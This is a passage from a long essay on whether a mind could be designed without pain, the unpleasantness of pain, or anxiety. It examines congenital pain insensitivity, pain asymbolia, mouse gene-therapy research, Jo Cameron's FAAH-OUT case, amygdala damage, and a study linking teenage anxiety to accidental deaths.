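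This fits the earlier study well. The patients seem to work out by effort what other people pick up from experience, which would explain why their success depended more on how empathic they were. But the scans cannot rule out every kind of simulation. The researchers could not measure the amygdala, a region important for emotion, because nearby bone interfered with the signal.

The insula and mid-cingulate cortex also respond to grief and social exclusion, and Danziger's team thought the patients might be using their own emotional pain to understand physical pain. If so, they learned about one kind of suffering from another, and their case doesn't show that a mind designed without any suffering could understand it.

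### Kahane's argument about a first pain

The philosopher Guy Kahane has argued that a person who feels pain for the first time learns something that no amount of information could have taught her. He adapted the argument from a thought experiment Frank Jackson published in 1982 about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she comes out and sees a ripe tomato, it seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that not all facts are physical.

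The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, describes a version of the Mary thought experiment in which Mary has congenital insensitivity to pain. She knows everything about the physiology of pain, invents a cure for her condition, takes it, and then burns her hand and learns what pain is like. According to Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, a person in this position also gains normative knowledge, which is knowledge of what is good or bad and what people have reason to do. She learns that pain is bad and, according to Mørch's account of his view, why people shouldn't inflict it on others.

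Kahane aims the argument at internalism, the view that a person's reasons for acting depend on her own desires or other motives. It can be filled in as follows:

1. Before the cure, Mary knows how pain works and knows that, when she feels it, she will want it to stop.
2. When she burns her hand, she learns that pain is bad and that she has a reason to avoid it.
3. If internalism is true, that reason comes from her wanting the pain to stop.
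4. But she already knew that she would want this, so internalism leaves her nothing new to learn about her reasons.
5. Since she did learn something new about them, internalism is false or incomplete.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which an internalist will probably reject. Perhaps the burn gave Mary a powerful new desire but no new knowledge. Or perhaps she learned to think in a new way about a fact she already knew, like someone who walks through a city after reading about it for years. Mørch thinks these replies may work better against Kahane than against her own claim that Mary learns why people in fact try to avoid pain.

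A sceptic can go further and deny that there are any facts about good and bad for Mary to learn. David Chalmers wrote that moral facts, unlike experiences, do not force themselves on us. Kahane called this odd, because "the badness of pain seems to force itself upon us". He is surely right about how it seems, since few people with a hand on a hot stove doubt that their pain is bad. But they are certain only about their own pain, and Mary needs a further step to conclude that a stranger's burn is just as bad.

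For the widow and her doctor, whether internalism is true matters less than whether pain is the only way to learn that pain is bad. In *Metaethical Experientialism*, the philosopher Andrew Lee argues that anyone who knows what extreme pain is like is in a position to know that it is bad. That could be true even if people could also learn this in other ways, just as tasting the sea is only one way to learn that it's salty.

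### Testing the argument against the patients

Danziger's patients are the closest people to Mary before her cure, and they seemed to know already what she is supposed to discover, that pain is bad. They could tell which injuries hurt most, recognize pain in a face, and feel some distress at a stranger's fall. The British girl stopped biting her fingers when adults gave her reasons to stop. If all these people did lack the knowledge that pain is bad, then it is possible to behave quite sensibly and sympathetically without it.

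Kahane's defenders can answer that this knowledge is second-hand. The patients believe that pain is bad because other people say so and scream when they feel it, much as a person blind from birth believes that the sky is blue. Mary, having burnt her hand, no longer has to rely on what others tell her. The video clips support this defence, since the patients' ratings dropped when they had neither a description nor a face to go by. On this view, they had learned to recognize how other people respond to pain without understanding the pain itself.

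However, second-hand knowledge is still knowledge. Most people know that cyanide is deadly without having tried it. Marco Loggia, a pain researcher, asked in Science News how a man can understand menstrual pain. A man can't remember such pain, but he can know that it is bad, believe a woman who says she needs to lie down, and bring her a painkiller. He may well underestimate the pain, as the patients underestimated the falls, but that is a reason for him to listen carefully rather than to go through it himself.

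Besides what other people told them, the patients could draw on their own experience of other kinds of suffering. Anyone who has grieved knows what it is like to want a feeling to end and be unable to end it, and can reasonably suppose that a broken leg is bad in a similar way. In *Knowing What It's Like*, Lee argues that such knowledge comes in degrees, from exact to approximate. Grief might give a patient a rough idea of pain, much as a mild burn gives most people a rough idea of a severe one.

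People who have never felt bodily pain may still have learned that suffering is bad by suffering in other ways. This helps explain how the patients could know so much, but it also limits their value as evidence against Kahane, because they can't show whether a person could learn this with no bad experience. The safest conclusion is that nobody needs to have felt bodily pain to know that it is bad. Judging how bad another person's pain is, when that person shows no sign of it, appears to be harder for someone who has never felt any.

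Something close to Mary's cure has happened. Minett and colleagues found that mice without Nav1.7 make unusually large amounts of their own pain-dulling opioids. They then gave naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, to a person born without Nav1.7. The patient never noticed brief bursts of painful heat without the drug but detected them 80% of the time with it, and also mentioned pain in a leg they had broken several times. The researchers wanted to know how the insensitivity worked, so they measured what the patient could detect. For Kahane's purposes, somebody would need to ask such a patient, before and after the drug, how bad various injuries are and how much other people's injuries matter. If the answers barely changed, it would be hard to argue that the first pain had taught the patient much about value.

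### A mind designed never to hurt

If an engineer built a mind that never felt pain and gave it a body, it would need some other way to notice damage. The children's injuries suggest that this system would have to work all the time, catch small strains as well as burns, and change how the body moves before the mind has thought about it. An upload without a body would not need most of this.

The mind would also have to deal with people who do feel pain. The engineer could give it descriptions of injuries and teach it to read faces, which the patients did well. It would have more trouble with someone lying quietly in a hospital bed, or an animal that hides its injuries. In those cases, it should expect its first guess to be too low and look for more evidence. Adding two points to every rating would not work, because the patients varied so much that a correction that suited one would be wrong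 for another. The mind would also need to care enough to make the effort to understand pain.

If Kahane is right that people learn something from a first pain, the engineer might give the mind one. But Kahane's argument would justify very little pain, because Mary learns her lesson from a single burn. A brief, fairly mild pain that the mind had agreed to could teach it first-hand that pain is bad. The mind still wouldn't know what years of back pain are like, but most people who can feel pain don't know that either. An accurate implanted memory might replace the pain, if somebody could make one.

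Removing emotional pain as well would be riskier. Danziger's patients may have understood the pain of broken bones partly because they had known grief or rejection, and a mind that had never felt bad in any way would have no such experience. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels little pain and little anxiety, is closer to that condition than those patients were. A mind that had never suffered would depend entirely on what others told it about suffering. It could be well informed as long as it believed them, but if everyone were like it, nobody could correct its mistakes from experience.

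## Pain that is noticed but not unpleasant

The children who broke bones without noticing felt no pain at all, so they also missed the information it carries. A designer could try to remove only the unpleasantness, building a mind that feels a strain in its ankle and knows where it is and how bad it is getting. This would be possible only if the unpleasantness of a pain can be separated from the rest of it, and useful only if the mind still looked after its ankle.

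### Two ratings for one pain

The unpleasantness of a pain usually rises and falls with its sensory part (its location, intensity and quality), so people seldom tell the two apart. Researchers therefore ask people to rate a pain's intensity and its unpleasantness separately. Similarly, a neighbour's music may be far more annoying at three in the morning than at noon, even if it is no louder.

Animals can't rate their pain. Laboratories usually poke an animal with a pin or a blunt object and watch for a flinch, according to Eric Yttri, a biologist at Carnegie Mellon University, in Sheedy and Pecchia's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Rethink Chronic Pain* (2026). A flinch indicates that the animal's nervous system has detected the poke. To study unpleasantness, researchers watch what the animal does next, such as licking the sore paw or trying to get away. They also test whether it prefers a chamber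 where it has had relief from pain.

If unpleasantness is a separate part of pain, it should be able to change while the pain's intensity stays the same. Pierre Rainville and colleagues tested this with hypnosis in 1997. Volunteers held a hand in painfully hot water (47 degrees Celsius) while a PET scanner tracked blood flow in their brains. The researchers suggested to the hypnotized volunteers that the pain would feel more unpleasant or, at other times, less. Ratings of unpleasantness followed the suggestions, while ratings of intensity stayed roughly the same. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobes, changed with the unpleasantness, but activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which maps sensations from the body's surface, did not.

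Hypnotized people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. The scans make that explanation less likely but can't rule it out, because the anterior cingulate cortex also helps to control attention and choose actions. In the group's 1999 follow-up, suggestions that the heat would feel stronger or weaker changed the ratings of both intensity and unpleasantness. So unpleasantness seems to depend partly on intensity, though it can also change while intensity stays the same. The volunteers were in a laboratory and had no injury to look after, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people with less unpleasant pain would protect themselves.

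### Surgery and morphine

In 1948, C. D. Hawkes and Nicholas Gotten reported on ten dying patients who had undergone prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections at the front of the brain, for pain that nothing else relieved. *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?* (Goldstick, 2023) quotes their report that the patients afterwards "realized some pain was present when they thought about it" but were indifferent to it. Severe pain ordinarily intrudes even when people are thinking about something else. These patients could safely ignore theirs because their doctors already knew what was wrong, but the same indifference would be dangerous for someone with undiagnosed appendicitis.

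Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don't Hurt*, points out that lobotomy patients still wince and pull away when something new hurts them. He thinks the operation may have made them less anxious about their long-lasting pain without making it less unpleasant. If so, it eased only one of the things that make a long illness miserable.

Morphine has a similar effect. After a dose, patients often say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, note that philosophers long used this as their standard example of pain without unpleasantness. The example has drawbacks, because the effect is brief and the patients reporting it are "very, very high on morphine".

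People who aren't bothered by an injury may not feel pain at all. Henry Beecher, an anaesthesiologist, found that many American soldiers badly wounded at Anzio in the Second World War denied being in pain or wanted nothing for it, although they complained as loudly as anyone about a clumsily inserted needle. Some scientists thought the soldiers had the sensation of pain but didn't react to it, because they were so glad to be alive. Goldstick reports that Ronald Melzack and K. L. Casey thought it more reasonable to say that the men felt no pain, because their brains had blocked the signals early on. Melzack and Casey wanted to avoid what they called the paradox of "nonpainful pain", and Goldstick agrees that people don't call a sensation pain unless they want to be rid of it.

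That is partly a dispute about a word. A designer can call the remaining sensation something else, provided the mind can still use it to locate the damage and judge how serious it is. But she needs to know whether the sensation remains, and indifference doesn't establish that it does, as Beecher's soldiers illustrate.

### Silencing opioid-sensitive cells in mice

Morphine acts on opioid receptors throughout the body, so it can also cause addiction and stop people breathing. A team led by Gregory Corder at the University of Pennsylvania tried to reproduce only morphine's effect on the unpleasantness of pain. *Nature* published the study in January 2026 (Penn Medicine, *Gene therapy 'switch' may offer non-addictive pain relief*, 2026). *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (Oswell, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint of the study, describes the method.

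The researchers first located the cells that respond to pain. They used mice whose neurons could be permanently labelled with a fluorescent marker if they were active at a chosen time, and repeatedly applied painful heat, at 55 degrees, to a hind paw. The labelled cells in the anterior cingulate cortex were concentrated in a stretch about 0.7 millimetres long. When the researchers applied the heat again two weeks later, 2.3 times as many cells were both labelled and active this time as in mice that had no painful stimulus, so some of the same cells respond to pain each time. About 30% of the cells that responded to pain in uninjured mice, and about 50% in mice with chronic pain, carried the gene for the mu-opioid receptor, on which morphine acts.

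The team then tested whether morphine needs these receptors. On a hot plate, mice pulled a paw back and began to lick it about a second later. A low dose of morphine lengthened this delay to about seven seconds, as if the reflex still worked but the pain took longer to bother the mouse. When the researchers deleted the receptor only in the anterior cingulate cortex, morphine no longer lengthened the delay, and it did less to reduce licking and guarding. When they restored the receptor there in mice that had lacked it everywhere, morphine worked again.

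To see what morphine does to the cells, Oswell and colleagues filmed mice through a glass floor. Software tracked 20 points on each body, sorted the movements into behaviors such as walking, grooming and licking the injured paw, and identified recurring patterns in how the mice switched between them. One pattern became more common after an injury and less common as the dose of morphine rose, so the researchers treated it as a sign of pain.

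Tiny microscopes on the heads of five mice recorded the activity of individual neurons at the same time. About a sixth of the neurons became more active when the mouse started licking its injured paw, and another sixth became less active. An injection of capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, raised activity in the region, and morphine lowered it again. In mice with a lasting nerve injury, these cells responded only weakly when licking began, and morphine restored their response. Morphine therefore seems to reduce the region's background activity and make the cells' responses to particular events more distinct.

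The gene therapy imitates the quieting effect. The researchers injected a virus carrying the gene for an artificial receptor and a synthetic version of the DNA that switches on the mu-opioid receptor gene. This DNA restricts the artificial receptor to opioid-sensitive cells. The receptor reversibly quiets those cells when the mouse receives a matching drug. In a test with a fluorescent marker in place of the artificial receptor, the virus worked in over 97% of the target cells.

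The team gave the therapy to 30 mice and a virus with only the marker to 19 others. They damaged a nerve supplying one hind paw in each mouse, waited three weeks, and then gave the drug daily for a week. The treated mice licked the injured paw less and spent less time in the behavior pattern associated with pain. They also licked, guarded and tried to escape less when the researchers applied hot water or cold acetone. The relief had not worn off by the end of the week. But the mice still reflexively pulled their paws away from thin filaments at about the same pressure as before.

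### What mouse behavior can establish

Yttri, who helped analyze the mice's behavior, hopes that the treatment will spare people agony while they "still feel the touch, the pressure, the reality of the injury". Mice can't report whether this happens, whereas Rainville's volunteers could say that the heat felt just as strong. A mouse that licks its paw less may have a weaker sensation, or the same sensation with less unpleasantness. An unchanged withdrawal reflex doesn't establish that the pain was as intense as before, because a spinal reflex can pull the paw away whatever the animal feels.

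The mouse may also be less inclined to do anything about the pain. The anterior cingulate cortex is involved in motivation and decisions, and a lethargic mouse would lick less even if it hurt just as much. The best evidence against this explanation is a related experiment in which Oswell and colleagues used light to silence pain-responsive, opioid-sensitive cells whenever a mouse entered one of two chambers. Over a week, mice with nerve injuries came to prefer that chamber, and they kept going there after the light was off. Uninjured mice showed no preference. The injured mice apparently sought out the effect, which lethargy wouldn't explain, and it probably wasn't a pleasure that healthy mice would also want. Relief from pain is the natural interpretation, but weaker pain would also be a relief, so even this test doesn't show whether silencing the cells reduced only the unpleasantness.

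Other work on mice supports the idea that reflexes and distress depend on partly different wiring. In *A molecularly defined basalo-prefrontal-thalamic circuit regulates sensory and affective dimensions of pain*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) stimulated connections from the prefrontal cortex to different parts of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Stimulating one connection made mice slower to pull away from heat and reduced their licking after a painful injection, while stimulating another reduced the licking without changing the reflexes.

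Relief also depends on which part of the anterior cingulate cortex is quieted. Juarez-Salinas, Braz and colleagues (2019), in *GABAergic cell transplants in the anterior cingulate cortex reduce neuropathic pain aversiveness*, relieved ongoing pain in mice by transplanting inhibitory cells into the front part of this region. When the transplants also filled the back part, the pain remained aversive, so quieting more of the region doesn't necessarily bring more relief.

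Even a precise treatment may remove something useful. Oswell and colleagues think mice lick an injury to soothe and protect it, so a treatment that reduces licking may also reduce care of the wound. This is less dangerous for a laboratory mouse than for a wild one. In people, surgeons have treated chronic pain with cingulotomy, which destroys part of the anterior cingulate cortex. Patients can still judge how strong a pain is and react to brief harmful stimuli, but they dwell on their pain less. Some also find it harder to concentrate, start actions and persist with them. The gene therapy is more selective than surgery, and Corder calls it a first step, but it has not reached clinical trials.

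### Patients who feel pain and ignore danger

People with pain asymbolia seem to feel pain without finding it unpleasant. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described this rare condition in 1928. It results from brain damage, usually after a stroke or a tumour in adulthood. *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) reports on six patients, all with damage to the insular cortex, a region folded deep into the side of the brain.

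Bain summarizes what these researchers saw when they tested patients with pinches, pinpricks, electric shocks, and hot and cold water. None of Berthier's patients pulled away or winced, and some patients smiled or laughed. The patients said they felt pain, and they sweated and their hearts sped up, as happens in other people. But they reported nothing unpleasant about the pain and didn't resent the tests.

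The patients mostly failed to protect themselves. Some of Berthier's patients were seriously injured outside the laboratory because they didn't withdraw from what was hurting them. Stengel's patients sometimes put their fingers into flames, and one woman pushed objects into her eyelids. Another patient recognized the horn of an approaching lorry but did nothing, and the lorry almost ran him over. Berthier and colleagues found that five of their six patients didn't react to verbal threats either, and the patients seemed unable to learn how to escape or protect themselves.

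The asymbolia patients even seemed worse at learning what to avoid than people who can't feel pain at all. This is surprising if their only problem is that pain has stopped being unpleasant. The British girl who felt no pain could still learn from what adults told her, but the asymbolia patients did worse despite having a painful sensation and many years' experience of normal pain.

### The dispute over asymbolia

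The philosopher Nikola Grahek's book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* made asymbolia well known in his field. He argued that patients with asymbolia have the sensory part of pain without the part that makes it unpleasant and moves people to act.

This explains why the patients don't wince, but not why one of them ignored a lorry. A lorry's horn doesn't hurt, and people who can't feel pain still try to avoid injury. Grahek suggested that the brain damage might also stop patients from attaching emotional significance to threatening sights and sounds. But, as Bain replies, that would not explain why they ignore verbal warnings. Someone who believes he is about to be injured has a reason to move, whatever the warning sounds like.

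In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein argues that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity, so they feel pain but don't respond to it. This single loss would explain their indifference to the lorry, the flames and the verbal threats. It fits the patients' reports less well, because if their pain is as unpleasant as anyone else's, they should presumably say so. It also leaves unclear why they don't even wince.

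Bain combines the two views. He thinks the patient's pain lacks its unpleasant part because the patient has stopped caring about his body. According to Bain, a pain is unpleasant when it represents part of one's body as damaged or in danger, and represents this as bad. Someone who doesn't care what happens to his body can register the damage without experiencing it as bad. The same lack of care makes the patient indifferent to the lorry.

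Bain's account fits the reported behavior best, but the evidence for all these accounts is thin. Grahek cites only six papers, each on a few patients, and some patients didn't fit the pattern, including one of Stengel's who grimaced. Trevor Griffith and Adrian Kind argue that philosophers shouldn't assume the patients feel pain at all. Two patients in a 1948 report insisted that a pinprick didn't hurt, even when it drew blood, and others had aphasia, a language disorder that makes their answers hard to interpret. Griffith and Kind also argue that the usual account contradicts itself, because if pain by definition has both a sensory and an unpleasant part, an experience with only the sensory part can't be pain.

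Duval and Klein reply that pain need not have a strict definition. Humans typically have kidneys, but a person without them, kept alive by dialysis, is still human, and a pain could likewise lack unpleasantness. They accept that the reports are ambiguous, but point out that some patients had no aphasia and did call their experience pain. They would say that anyone who never called it pain had some other condition.

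They also think that asymbolia may be an extreme form of depersonalization, in which people feel detached from their own bodies and sensations. By some estimates, as many as 70% of people experience depersonalization at least once. Klein and Duval (2023), in *Is pain asymbolia a deficit or a syndrome?*, trace the disagreement to a historical split between German and French traditions. The German tradition treats asymbolia as a specific failure to process what pain means, while the French tradition treats it as one symptom of a wider disturbance.

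These views matter to a designer because they differ on what she would have to avoid removing. If Klein is right, asymbolia is a poor guide to what happens when only unpleasantness is removed, because the patients lost their concern for their bodies instead. If Grahek is right, the patients did lose unpleasantness, but their other problems suggest that they lost something else as well. Neither view supports the conclusion that a mind without unpleasant pain would put its fingers into flames. Bain's view poses the greatest difficulty for her, because it suggests that a mind that cares about its body will tend to find damage to it unpleasant.

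### Whether a warning can work without hurting

The treated mice still pulled their paws away, so a quick reflex doesn't seem to need much unpleasantness. Slower kinds of protection are harder to preserve. Someone with a sprained ankle has to keep weight off it for days, even while thinking about something else. The lobotomy patients noticed their pain when they thought about it, so it could warn them only if they remembered to check. A painless warning would need to keep interrupting people until they dealt with the damage.

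Such a warning might become unpleasant for that reason. Bain attributes to the philosopher George Pitcher the view that an unpleasant pain is a sensation of damage that a person wants to end for its own sake. Brady's account of unpleasantness is similar. If the warning works by making the mind want it to stop, then on these accounts the designer has again built an unpleasant pain. She would instead have to make the mind want to protect its ankle, and use the warning to signal when to do so.

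Bain's view also allows this, because he thinks pain is unpleasant only when the experience itself represents damage as bad. The designed mind could believe that damage is bad, and care about it, without having such an experience. People born unable to feel pain already protect themselves partly in this way, but they lack the constant information about strain that the designed mind would have.

So a warning can probably work without hurting, at least against dangers that reflexes can handle or that a person can think about in time. None of these cases involves someone who promptly notices every injury, cares about it, feels nothing unpleasant and stays healthy for years. David Pearce's proposal to replace all suffering would need minds like that. The case for removing unpleasantness is much stronger for chronic pain, which often continues after the tissue has healed, when there is little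 left to warn about.

The result may not carry over to fear or grief. Rainville's volunteers could still report the heat of the water when it became less unpleasant. A widow's grief has no equivalent of the heat. If she were asked to rate how strong her grief is apart from how bad it feels, she might not understand the question. The experiments on pain don't show whether she would still be grieving without the unpleasantness, which is the constitutive question again.

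Asymbolia does suggest that a person can lose some bad feelings and keep others. The patients didn't seem afraid when researchers came at them with hammers and knives, but Bain cites evidence that they could still have other negative emotions. Removing the unpleasantness of pain might therefore leave grief unchanged. The loss of fear makes more sense if fear of injury, like unpleasant pain, depends on caring about one's body.

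Grief may depend in a similar way on caring about another person. If so, a doctor could spare the widow her grief by making her indifferent to her husband, but she would have good reason to refuse. She wants something closer to what hypnosis did for the volunteers, who presumably cared about their hands as much as before. But unlike the widow, the volunteers knew that what they cared about would be fine.

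## People who feel little or no anxiety

Fear is a response to a present danger, while anxiety concerns one that may never arrive. Worrying about a danger may help someone avoid it, but anxiety probably spoils more days for most people than injuries do, so a designer would be tempted to remove it. A few people seem to feel very little anxiety. The best known is Jo Cameron, a former special education teacher in Scotland, who also feels very little pain.

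### Jo Cameron

Researchers learned of Cameron when she was 66, after surgeons removed a small bone at the base of her thumb. The operation is normally painful, but she took only paracetamol afterwards and rated her pain at zero out of ten. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes what doctors and geneticists then found. A year before the thumb operation, she had needed a new hip because arthritis had badly damaged the joint without hurting her. She had broken a wrist painlessly, and she often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a "pleasant glow".

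At 70, she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. These cover only the previous two weeks, so anyone who had a calm fortnight could score zero. She also said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident, and reported long-standing memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence. Her account of her whole life is far more striking than the scores, but researchers mostly have to take her word for it.

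Cameron's first husband, who had bipolar disorder, killed himself, and she went back to work the day after the funeral. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten article *Profile* quotes her as saying she had looked at the state he was in and thought, "Maybe it's good". She knew this sounded cold but insisted that she wasn't. In her view, you help a person as much as you can, and when you no longer can, "you have to help everyone else".

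This is close to what the doctor offers the widow. If grief has to hurt, Cameron did not grieve. But she seems to have learned something. She accepts the limits of what she could do and turns to what other people need, and both are signs of wisdom. Her remark also resembles redemptive processing, which Weststrate and Glück linked to well-being but not to wisdom. A few quoted sentences aren't enough to tell which description fits her better.

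Alexander found no sign that Cameron is callous. She was known for her kindness and patience with very difficult pupils, gets on well with her two children, and goes to political protests. She also cries at sad films, which seems odd for someone supposedly unable to suffer. Perhaps she feels sad without wanting the sadness to end, as other people do when they choose to watch one. If so, she may have more of the normal range of emotion than her test scores suggest.

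### The FAAH and FAAH-OUT genes

Habib and colleagues traced Cameron's condition to two genetic variants. Both affect FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, which the body makes and which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. One variant changes a single letter of the FAAH gene and makes the enzyme less active. About a quarter of all copies of the gene carry this change, so it can't explain such a rare condition on its own. The other, much rarer variant is a deletion of about 8,000 letters of DNA near FAAH, including the beginning of a gene that the researchers named FAAH-OUT.

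Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, investigated how the missing DNA could matter even though it lies outside the FAAH gene. They cut the same stretch out of human kidney cells, and FAAH activity fell by about half. FAAH-OUT seems to stop the cell from attaching chemical tags that would switch FAAH off. The missing stretch also contains a sequence that boosts FAAH directly. They therefore propose that Cameron makes less of the enzyme, so anandamide builds up and reduces her pain and anxiety.

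The earlier steps in this explanation are well supported. Cameron's blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the blood of four comparison subjects, and roughly three times as much of two related molecules. The evidence for the last step, from anandamide to her calm temperament, comes mostly from other research. Mice without FAAH feel less pain from heat. Mice and people with the common variant show less anxiety and are better at fear extinction, or learning that something that used to signal danger is now safe. A designer might prefer improving fear extinction to removing fear altogether, because a mind could still become afraid but would recover sooner.

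Cameron's relatives provide some support. Her son, who has the deletion but not the common variant, reports being somewhat insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter lack the deletion and feel pain normally. Either Cameron inherited the deletion from her father, who seldom needed painkillers, or it arose for the first time in her.

The most serious challenge comes from a Twitter user called the_megabase, who searched UK Biobank, a large database of British volunteers' genes and health. According to Astral Codex Ten, the_megabase found a few people with both of Cameron's variants, and none of them was unusually resistant to pain. The analysis is unpublished and pseudonymous, so it doesn't refute the genetic explanation. But most claims that a single gene produces a remarkable trait have failed when researchers checked them in more people. Cameron's temperament may be partly due to other,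 unidentified genes.

### What one case can show

Cameron held down a job, raised children and reached old age without ordinary amounts of pain and anxiety. This is good evidence against the claim that everyone needs them to do so, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about everyone.

We can learn much less from Cameron's case about how risky such a life is. Doctors noticed her because she lived long enough to need operations on her hip and hand. Suppose ten people were born like her and five died in accidents before they were thirty. Coroners would probably have recorded the deaths as ordinary accidents, and doctors who met one of the survivors could still have concluded that the condition was harmless.

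Cameron has been injured, and doctors who examined her found multiple scars on her arms and the backs of her hands. She had told them that her wounds healed quickly and left little or no scar. Alexander goes further, saying that they heal without scars, and describes her accidents with stoves as very mild. Because Cameron feels little anxiety and little pain, it is hard to say how much each lack contributed to her injuries. A more anxious person might have kept her hands further from the stove, and someone who felt pain would have pulled them away sooner. Her case therefore can't show how much difference anxiety makes by itself.

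### Fear and panic without an amygdala

A patient known as S.M. allows a better test because her condition mainly affects fear. Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare disorder, damaged the amygdala on both sides of her brain. *The Amygdala and Politics* reports that she has a profound absence of fear but that her other emotions, such as happiness and anger, are largely intact.

S.M. could not identify fear in pictures of faces. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, she also couldn't draw a frightened face, though she could draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted ones. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* reports that other patients with amygdala damage have failed tests of whether their bodies prepare for something unpleasant, including whether they sweat in anticipation, startle more easily when threatened, and learn to react to a warning signal.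 Such patients also rate strangers as more approachable and trustworthy than healthy people do. This might make life pleasant, but it could also put them at risk from strangers who mean them harm.

S.M.'s trouble with faces is surprising, because people born unable to feel pain can recognize it in faces well. Her brain damage arose very early, which may explain the difference. Patients whose amygdala is damaged later in life recognize fearful faces normally, so some researchers think people need the amygdala to learn about fear but not to remember what they have learned. If they are right, a period of ordinary fear early in life might teach a mind something that it would keep after the fear was gone. Kahane makes a similar claim about a first pain.

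However, S.M. may fail to use the information in other people's eyes, which are important for recognizing fear. If so, a designer could try to direct a mind's attention to the eyes without making it afraid. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* gives further reasons for caution, since about half of the reported patients with amygdala damage recognize fear normally, and S.M. herself shows a normal range of emotion in company.

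S.M. could still panic. Researchers can provoke panic by having people breathe air rich in carbon dioxide, for example in one deep breath of a 35% mixture. *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation* explains that healthy volunteers become very anxious, with racing hearts and a feeling that they can't get enough air, but rarely have a full panic attack. People with amygdala damage on both sides can have full attacks, and seem to have them more often than healthy people. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* suggests that a healthy amygdala may help hold panic back.

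The brain can produce terror without the amygdala, probably using other regions that respond to signals from inside the body. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* lists the hypothalamus and parts of the brainstem among the likely candidates. A designer who removed the amygdala would therefore take away much of a person's ability to anticipate danger but leave her capable of one of the worst experiences fear can cause.

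A lack of anxiety might also make a person less kind. *The Amygdala and Politics* reports that patients with damage to one part of the amygdala were less generous than healthy people, and that their generosity fell more steeply as the recipient became less close to them. Concern for others is part of wisdom, so this would be a serious loss. But the damaged region does more than produce fear, so the patients' lower generosity may not come from feeling less fear. Cameron's patience with her pupils also suggests that a calm person need not be selfish.

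### Anxious teenagers and accidental deaths

Cameron and S.M. are very unusual, so we may learn little from their lives about ordinary differences in anxiety. Lee, Wadsworth and Hotopf (2006), in *The protective role of trait anxiety*, studied those differences in 4,070 men and women born in Britain in 1946. Teachers had judged how anxious the participants were at 13 and 15, and the participants had filled in a personality questionnaire at 16. The researchers then looked at which participants had died and what they had died of.

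Teenagers with low anxiety were more likely to die in accidents by the age of 25. Those whom teachers had rated as less anxious at 13 died in accidents at almost six times the rate of the others (hazard ratio 5.9). For the ratings at 15, the hazard ratio was only 1.8. Marginal Revolution's *The benefits, and costs, of anxiety* (2006) reports that, for the ratings at 13, about 0.1% of the anxious teenagers and 0.72% of the less anxious ones died in accidents before 25, a difference of roughly six deaths per thousand people.

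These figures depend on very few deaths. The survey covered 5,362 people, and 0.1% of them would be only about five. Even fewer anxious teenagers must have died, so one or two more deaths could have changed the comparison a lot. The results for ages 13 and 15 also differ widely, which is another reason not to take the figure of 5.9 too literally.

People with low anxiety may also have other traits that cause accidents. A teacher might describe both a calm boy and a reckless boy as not anxious, though only the reckless one is likely to race a motorcycle. Sex is another possible confounder, since young men die in accidents more often than young women, and teachers may have been slower to notice anxiety in boys. Anxious teenagers may also have stayed at home more, which would make them safer without making them better at handling danger. A designer would want to separate these explanations,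 because a mind could be cautious without being anxious, and staying at home has disadvantages.

After the age of 25, the pattern reversed. People who had been less anxious at 15 or 16 died of non-accidental causes at about 0.7 times the rate of the others. For the ratings at 13, the hazard ratio was zero because nobody in the low-anxiety group died of these causes, but that is probably due to the group's small size. *Increased mortality among people with anxiety disorders*, a study of the Danish population, also found higher death rates among people diagnosed with these disorders, though a disorder is much more severe than an anxious temperament.

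The researchers thought the early benefits of anxiety might be "balanced by corresponding survival deficits in later life", according to the British Psychological Society. Which effect is larger depends on whether one counts deaths or years of life lost. Far more people die of illness after 25 than in accidents before it, but a person who dies at 20 loses many more years. If the results are right, the best amount of anxiety may change with age. A designer could give a mind more anxiety at 18, when it might prevent a fatal accident, and less at 50.

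### Danger, preparation and reflection

Anxiety may help people detect danger, motivate them to prepare for it, and make them reflect on what matters to them.

The experiments on amygdala damage mainly test whether people detect danger. They suggest that a mind without fear would need some other way to notice threats in faces and learn which signals come before harm. An engineer might be able to build one, since recognizing a dangerous situation doesn't obviously require feeling bad about it.

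The British study can't separate the effects of detection from those of preparation. An anxious teenager might survive because she notices a speeding car sooner, or because she decided the day before not to ride with a driver who drinks. Cameron taught, raised children and looked after a sick husband, which suggests that people can prepare for the future without much anxiety. She presumably did these things because she cared about the people who depended on her and knew what would happen if she didn't.

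None of these cases tests whether anxiety makes people reflect, which is the most important question for wisdom. A man who worries about his father's health may realize that he has been spending his weekends on work he doesn't care about. But the worry could also keep him awake thinking about hospitals and inheritance tax, and leave him no wiser. In the study by Dorfman and colleagues, reliving social conflicts did not make people wiser, so a feeling can hold people's attention without improving their thinking.

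Researchers could measure people's wise reasoning before and after treatment for anxiety. If people who became calmer thought less about what they valued, a designer would have a reason to keep some anxiety. If they examined themselves more honestly because doing so no longer frightened them, the designer would have a reason to remove some.

### The Far Out Initiative

The Far Out Initiative, which Michael Sparks founded in 2023 in conversation with David Pearce, has tried to reproduce Cameron's condition. Its *An Update* (2026) describes the company's original plan and its reasons for abandoning it.

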